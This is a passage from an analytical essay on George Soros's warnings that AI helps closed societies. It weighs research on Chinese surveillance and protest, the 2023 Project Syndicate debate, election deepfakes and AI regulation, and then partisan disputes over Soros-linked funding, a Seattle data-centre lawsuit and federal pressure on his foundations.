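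Later work on China mostly reaches similar conclusions. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, located cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared them with 136,330 protests. It reports that cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, particularly where cameras were dense. Camera density alone made no reliable difference across a city. In the most heavily watched spots there were fewer protests within 200 metres, though some protests may have moved a street or two away. These are associations, but the paper agrees with Beraja and colleagues about cameras, which is reassuring because the two studies measured cameras in quite different ways.

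The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes how Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, analysed 51,611 government contracts. Chinese cities use GPS tracking and live photographs to check that grid workers, who monitor households and mediate disputes, are doing their rounds. Cities that adopted such tools saw fewer protests. This qualifies Soros's 2022 prediction that Xi would fail because nobody dared to tell him the truth. City governments can use the technology to detect skipped patrols, but it probably does much less to make senior officials admit that a national policy is failing.

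Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that monitoring makes Chinese citizens more compliant at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to being monitored and reassess the risk of disobeying.

### Is the advantage one-sided?

None of these studies compares what AI does for closed societies with what it does for open ones, so none tests Soros's claim that AI's effect is asymmetric. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's stability mainly to AI, and they note that democracies also gain from technologies they fund, such as the internet, which grew out of military research.

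Carrozza and colleagues come closest to a direct rebuttal, though they do not name Soros. They reject the assumption that AI "asymmetrically benefits autocracies" and point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has grown. Despite heavy censorship, protests against lockdowns spread across the country in 2022 and ended in open criticism of the central leadership. Surveillance does not remove the grievances of people who have lost their wages or land. Carrozza and colleagues add that it may itself erode the public trust that keeps people from protesting.

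There might have been even more protest without the technology, as Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge, so rising protest does not show that the technology fails. Their evidence is compatible with the finding in *AI-tocracy*, since a tool can remove a quarter of the effect of one cause of unrest while other causes get worse. They do refute the idea of "total control", which Soros had said a working social credit system would give Xi.

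They also think a worry like Soros's applies better to countries other than China. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy much of the surveillance equipment ready-made. Carrozza and colleagues conclude that AI is on balance more enabling than constraining for countries already becoming autocratic. Soros divided the world into open and closed societies, which left little room for the countries in between.

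The evidence supports a narrower claim than Soros's. Facial recognition helps Chinese police prevent some protests, and police contracts help Chinese firms develop the technology. It is still unknown whether AI helps dictatorships more than democracies, because nobody has measured its effect on both.

### The 2023 essays at Project Syndicate

Project Syndicate's *The AI Apocalypse?* introduced Soros's June 2023 essay together with several others on AI. It presented them almost as a debate, in which one group sees "a potential solution" to the problem Soros raised and another writer "takes issue" with pessimism. The editors made that connection themselves. Three of the essays share a subject with Soros's, but none of them mentions him by name.

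Jim O'Neill, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs Asset Management, clearly had people other than Soros in mind in *The poverty of AI pessimism* (O'Neill, 2023). He wrote that his doubts began at a dinner a couple of months earlier, when AI experts warned that millions of well-paid jobs were at risk. He replied that ageing countries need higher productivity and that AI could provide it, for instance in health care. This may be right, but Soros made no forecast about jobs in his essay.

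Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, responded to technology leaders who had warned of profound risks from AI and to a poll in which nearly half of respondents feared that it could end humanity. In an essay that Diplomatic Courier reprinted as *The Inflated Sum of AI Fears*, he called this view "astonishingly pessimistic". He argued that technology was largely responsible for the fall in child mortality from 43 percent in 1800 to 4 percent in 2017, and he expected AI to keep improving human welfare.

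On democracy, Strain thought companies would profit from tools that authenticate videos, which would limit the harm from deepfakes, and that AI tutors would produce better-informed citizens. Soros had not weighed the benefit of such tutors to open societies. But a dictatorship can use AI tutors too, and choose what they teach. Strain never mentioned state surveillance, so he did not answer Soros's main argument. Technology can raise living standards nearly everywhere and still make it easier for some governments to stay in power.

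Johnson, Acemoglu and Barmack (2023), in *Will Democracies Stand Up to Big Brother?*, agreed with much of what Soros said. Simon Johnson and Daron Acemoglu are economists at MIT, and Sylvia Barmack was then a student at the University of Michigan. They thought AI was making it easier for authoritarian leaders to enforce their rules, and that China was unlikely to cooperate in restraining the technology. They also worried about employers in democracies, citing an estimate that the share of large employers tracking workers digitally had doubled since the start of the pandemic, to 60 percent.

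They proposed that democracies admit only products that fully comply with surveillance safeguards. They also suggested limiting patents on surveillance technology to give investors less reason to fund it.

The market-access proposal challenges Soros's inference that rules must be universal because some would cheat. If a manufacturer that ignores the safeguards loses its American and European customers, it may do better by complying, even if its own government never signs an agreement. Democracies would still need to agree among themselves, which is difficult, but they would not need Beijing's consent.

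Trade rules work best on firms that depend on exports, and much of the surveillance industry does not. Beraja and colleagues identified only 176 export deals among 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. A company that lives on contracts from Chinese police would lose little if it were shut out of Europe. Johnson and colleagues also objected to buying ordinary goods from countries that subject workers to intolerable surveillance. Refusing those goods would give democracies far more leverage, but it would raise prices for their own consumers and probably provoke retaliation. Customs officers would also struggle to verify how a factory treats its workers.

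The proposal would also do little about the machines beyond human control that Soros had read about in Hinton, since a government could develop one without exporting anything. It is only a partial answer, but it shows that Soros was too quick to conclude from the lack of global agreement that nobody knew what to do.

People who wanted AI regulation gave Soros's position some support without backing him personally. Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, and Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO argued in the same collection for controlling AI's risks and steering its development. Even O'Neill and Strain, who objected to the pessimism about AI, accepted that it needed some regulation.

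### Was he an alarmist?

Soros's most testable warning in 2023 was about AI in the 2024 elections. There were real abuses, such as the calls New Hampshire voters received in January 2024, in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote in the primary. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, found no intent to deceive in half the cases they examined for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They thought people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the American result, but warned that the data were poor. Soros was right to expect misuse but seems to have overestimated its importance, at least in that year.

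Soros's pessimism about regulation has been only partly borne out. He expected Congress to struggle to pass anything like an "AI Bill of Rights", and California acted first, with a law in force since January 2026 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union has banned some kinds of social scoring since February 2025 and restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. These European rules address the instruments of control that Soros feared and protect Europeans without China's agreement, but they do nothing for someone under surveillance in Xinjiang. His claim that global rules are unattainable could still turn out to be true.

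## How American partisan politics shaped the response

In January 2019, Soros and the Trump administration largely agreed about China. In his Davos speech, Soros called Vice President Mike Pence's hawkish October 2018 address on China "seminal" and praised Matt Pottinger, a White House adviser who favoured tougher policies. Chandler and Barrett (2019), in *At Davos, a Tale of Two Chinas*, noted how closely this aligned Soros with Trump, although American conservatives had long treated Soros as a bogeyman. China's vice president, Wang Qishan, had criticised Trump's "America First" policies in his own Davos speech that week, so Soros was in effect arguing Washington's side.

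Soros and the Trump administration agreed only narrowly on China, since Soros opposed Trump's wider trade war. The administration also did not need Soros to persuade it. Trump had signed a law restricting federal purchases of Huawei and ZTE equipment in August 2018, five months before Soros called for a crackdown on both companies. Republicans could therefore share his view of Chinese technology without crediting him.

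It is hard to tell whether the overlap won Soros any conservative support on AI. Any support it did win had little visible effect on his general reputation.

### Soros in the polls

In May 2023, a few weeks before Soros published his essay on AI, Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,002 likely voters for *George Soros: Cartoon Villain?* (2023). Overall, 24 percent viewed him favourably and 51 percent unfavourably. The results by party were:

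| | Democrats | Republicans | Unaffiliated |
|---|---|---|---|
| View Soros favourably | 36% | 20% | 14% |
| View him very unfavourably | 23% | 55% | 41% |
| Think his donations have helped American politics | 44% | 21% | 19% |
| Think his donations have harmed it | 31% | 62% | 55% |

Republicans dislike Soros most, but he is also unpopular with independents, and only about a third of Democrats view him favourably. Linking an opponent to him is therefore a low-risk attack. It probably puts off many Republicans and independents, while few Democrats like him enough to see the link as a recommendation.

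Napolitan News Service's *Favorability of America's Top Billionaires* (2025) found that 17 percent of 1,000 registered voters viewed Soros favourably and 41 percent unfavourably. He was the only billionaire in the survey whom a majority of Republicans (51 percent) viewed unfavourably. Zuckerberg's unfavourable rating was higher, at 52 percent, but his favourable rating was more than double Soros's.

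The Rasmussen poll also included a question about an attack by Elon Musk, who had compared Soros to the comic-book villain Magneto and written that Soros "hates humanity". Forty-seven percent of voters agreed, and 54 percent of Republicans agreed strongly. The pollsters quoted Musk's accusation without an opposing view, which may have inflated these figures. Musk's remark was not about technology. He had signed an open letter that March asking AI developers to pause work on their most powerful systems, so he and Soros were, if anything, on the same side about AI.

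Hungary's government also attacked Soros over migration. This was the subject of its best-known campaigns against him, in 2017 and 2018, and the first billboards went up months before he criticised technology platforms at Davos.

These two polls measure what voters think of Soros, and neither included a question about AI. To find out how his name affects agreement with an argument, a researcher would have to show randomly chosen groups the same statement about AI, attribute it to Soros for only some of them, and compare how many people agreed. Favourability ratings cannot replace that experiment, because a Republican who detests Soros may still think China's use of AI is dangerous.

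### Democracy Works

Before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI and Anthropic each arranged to show users voting information from Democracy Works, a Brooklyn nonprofit that helps people register and vote. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, covered the arrangements under the headline *AI Giants Turn To George Soros-Funded Nonprofit For Election Information*. In the article, Stoll reported that the group had received money from Soros's Open Society and from Pierre Omidyar, another billionaire who has spent heavily against Trump.

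Stoll called the Soros funding consistent with Democracy Works' "partisan activity". As examples, Stoll cited the group's support for wider use of mail-in voting and its chief executive Luis Lozada's criticism of the government for punishing universities over pro-Palestinian protests. Stoll also saw a "peculiar focus" on impeachment in the group's description of what a senator does, but the sentence also lists writing laws and approving presidential nominations, and the Constitution gives the Senate all of these jobs.

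The point about mail-in voting is more relevant, because a guide written by people who favour postal ballots might steer voters towards them. But Stoll cited no errors in the deadlines, polling places or rules that Democracy Works publishes. The article also left out the size and date of the Soros grant, so readers could not tell whether he was a major funder.

A company that chooses a private group as its chatbot's source on elections should expect questions about that group's politics. Those questions would be just as valid if Soros had never given money to Democracy Works. Google and Meta told ABC News that they would prioritise official sources, which largely avoids the problem.

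Soros had warned in 2023 that AI would spread disinformation during elections, and Anthropic said it formed its partnership to protect against such disinformation. Stoll did not mention Soros's warning, and the Daily Wire's story described Soros only as a donor.

### The same argument about other donors

Other funders have faced the same argument. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) described this complex as a network of donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Sacks singled out Open Philanthropy, which was backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

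Sacks relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She argues that a handful of donors have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity, and that Open Philanthropy gave by far the most. To show that this money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans.

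That gap is poor evidence about the donors, because China and the United States also differ in economic growth, press freedom and much else. Sacks would have needed to show that what the donors paid for made Americans more fearful.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a good reason to doubt that donors had bought public opinion on AI. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If the donors did try to buy public opinion, they do not seem to have persuaded most people to share their main fear. Adelstein added that a risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. Open Philanthropy said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

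Sacks was partly right, because groups that share a donor, such as some of Soros's grantees, may not have reached their views independently. But he also had his own interests, as a venture capitalist who wanted little or no regulation of AI.

Sacks's attack also suggests how useful Soros's name is to critics. The Daily Wire could simply name Soros, while Sacks had to coin a label and explain who the donors were.

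### The Seattle lawsuit

On November 4, 2026, the day after the midterms, Impresa Legal Group (2026) announced a class action on behalf of an electrician named Monte Pringle against the Foundation to Promote Open Society and six other defendants. The firm described the targets as extremist groups and foreign-funded organisations. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, covered the complaint in *Soros Groups Orchestrated China-Funded Scheme To Harass Seattle Data Center Developers* (Catenacci, 2026), and no other newsroom appears to have covered it in comparable detail.

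Pringle alleges that foreign money, mostly from China, passed through the foundation and the Proteus Fund, a separate left-leaning nonprofit, to activists who opposed data centres around Seattle. The other defendants are three local activists and two chapters of Indivisible, the group behind the "No Kings" protests against Trump. He accuses the activists and their groups of entering construction sites without permission, blocking entrances and threatening workers with violence. Catenacci reports that Pringle says he lost at least $200,000 in wages.

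According to AiSeek's automated summary, *Impresa Legal Group files suit over alleged harassment of data-center workers* (2026), Pringle's lawyers filed in the federal court for western Washington. Their claims include interference with contracts and civil conspiracy, and they seek both compensation and punitive damages.

The evidence for Chinese money is thin. According to Catenacci, the complaint identifies no specific foreign payment to the nonprofits. It relies on federal investigations that supposedly "point to at least partial Chinese government funding". Pringle's lawyer, Rich Kelsey, was more cautious than the Free Beacon's headline and said the funding "may trace back to foreign economic competitors". Catenacci also mentions that a fund belonging to the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss has given Indivisible more than $7 million, but this foreign-linked money has no evident connection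 with China or Soros.

The account of the harm also has gaps. Catenacci writes that Seattle's moratorium on new data centres had an acute impact on Pringle, but the only lost job in the article was on a Microsoft project in Malaga. Malaga is in central Washington, across the Cascade mountains, where a Seattle ordinance has no force. The city council adopted the one-year moratorium only in June 2026, by nine votes to none. Pringle says he lost work over the two years before the suit, so the moratorium cannot explain all of it.

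If protesters did threaten workers, that is serious no matter who paid them, and Pringle would have a grievance against those protesters. To implicate the foundation, he would need to show that it knowingly supported what they did. The Chinese connection makes the story much more alarming but adds little to this part of the case, because harassment would harm him just as much if the money were American.

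An Open Society Foundations spokesperson called the suit "frivolous" and said it was built on conspiracy theories. The spokesperson denied that the foundations had funded or coordinated any campaign to harass data centre workers, and said they do not accept foreign funding. These denials cover the main charges but do not rule out a general grant to a group that also opposes data centres. Such a grant would be weak evidence of conspiracy, as a grant was in the case of Freedom from Facebook.

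No court appears to have ruled on the claims by early December 2026, so they remain allegations.

The allegations are odd because Soros, who set up the foundations, is one of Xi's harshest critics. His record makes a knowing partnership with Beijing unlikely, and the foundations have billions of dollars of his money, so they have no obvious need for one. His record does not disprove the claim, however, since his son now runs the foundations and a nonprofit can be mistaken about where a donation came from.

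### Who opposes data centres

Pringle's suit draws on a wider Republican suspicion that China is behind American opposition to data centres. Trump said in August 2026 that China "could not be happier" with the movement. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, called for a federal investigation after the Bitcoin Policy Institute linked several campaigns to organisations with ties to the Chinese government.

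Musk's company xAI, which builds data centres, reported finding 200,000 inauthentic Chinese accounts on its social network. According to Catenacci, hundreds of them had posted against data centres, which is fewer than one in 200.

Three months before the lawsuit, Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, reviewed the main reports of foreign influence in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026). He accepted that foreign governments have reasons to interfere and have done so before, but he thought the evidence consisted mostly of ineffective bots, critical coverage in Chinese state media, and a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party who funds fringe American groups. He acknowledged that such groups had helped to block data centres in one or two places, alongside many angry locals. His examples of exaggerated coverage included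 a graphic from the Free Beacon.

Masley cited two polls of registered voters by Heatmap, a climate news outlet. In August 2025, voters were evenly split on having a data centre built near them. By May 2026, 71 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favour. Masley's domestic explanation for the change is more likely than Chinese influence, because American news coverage, social media and ordinary fights over land use reach far more people than the foreign efforts he describes. However, the polls do not show what caused the change, and someone who suspects China could point to its speed. Masley also calls himself pro-market and does not sympathise with the backlash, so he has no obvious motive to flatter its supporters.

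A later case fits the exception he allowed for. Catenacci (2026), in *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center*, reported that a chapter of the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a Marxist-Leninist group, had helped a small Georgia coalition stop a project near Atlanta. The alleged link to China involves Neville Roy Singham, an American who backs the party. Even if the whole account is right, it is evidence about Singham's money, not Soros's.

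The opposition also extends well beyond the left. In *The unlikely coalition behind the campaign against data centers*, written for the conservative Washington Examiner, Rosen (2026) found unease among rural residents of Republican states and some Republican politicians. In November 2026 voters across the country approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centre construction. A foreign campaign might add a little to a movement of that size, but it is hard to believe that one created it.

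Seattle also had critics, some of whom worked in the industry. Claims Journal's *Amazon Workers Say Data Center Testimony Prompted HR Calls* (2026) reported that three Amazon employees had testified in favour of regulating data centres. They accused the company of violating a city ordinance by interrogating them afterwards.

Private firms now sell opposition research, of the kind Definers did for Facebook, on critics of AI and data centres. *Private Intelligence Firms Are Selling Dossiers on AI and Data Center Critics* (Boguslaw, 2026) describes companies monitoring some of the hundreds of grassroots groups that oppose data centres and AI. The 2018 research concerned Soros and a coalition in Washington, but the newer work can reach people who have only opposed a data centre near their homes and who have much less money to defend themselves.

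### Federal pressure on the foundations

The Seattle suit came when the Open Society Foundations were already under pressure from the Trump administration. In 2025 the administration began a broad effort to influence nonprofits and their funders through executive orders, withheld funding and threats of investigation. Beaty (2026), in *‘We will not be intimidated into silence’*, reported that the administration had singled out the Soros family, accusing it of supporting violence and fostering division.

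Trump's allies in Congress asked the tax authorities and the Justice Department to investigate nonprofits that they accused of supporting terrorism or illegal immigration. In December 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, ordered law enforcement to investigate nonprofits that support antifa, a loose label for far-left groups, which Trump has designated a domestic terrorist organisation. When Beaty asked whether the Justice Department was looking into Open Society, a spokesperson said the department does not comment on investigations.

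The foundations responded in May 2026 by pledging $300 million over five years for democratic rights and economic security in the United States. They set aside $20 million of it for that year to fund lawsuits over rights and the rule of law, the defence of nonprofits, and work to track government corruption. Laleh Ispahani, who runs their American programme, said they were continuing their work "unabated". Alex Soros called rights and broad prosperity the best defence against "a closed society", using his father's term for governments like China's to describe a danger at home.

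These official accusations concern violence, immigration and protest, and officials would probably have made them whatever George Soros had said about AI. Cotton's request could connect them to the dispute over AI, because if the Justice Department investigates foreign money behind the opposition to data centres, it could look at a Soros foundation already identified in Pringle's complaint.
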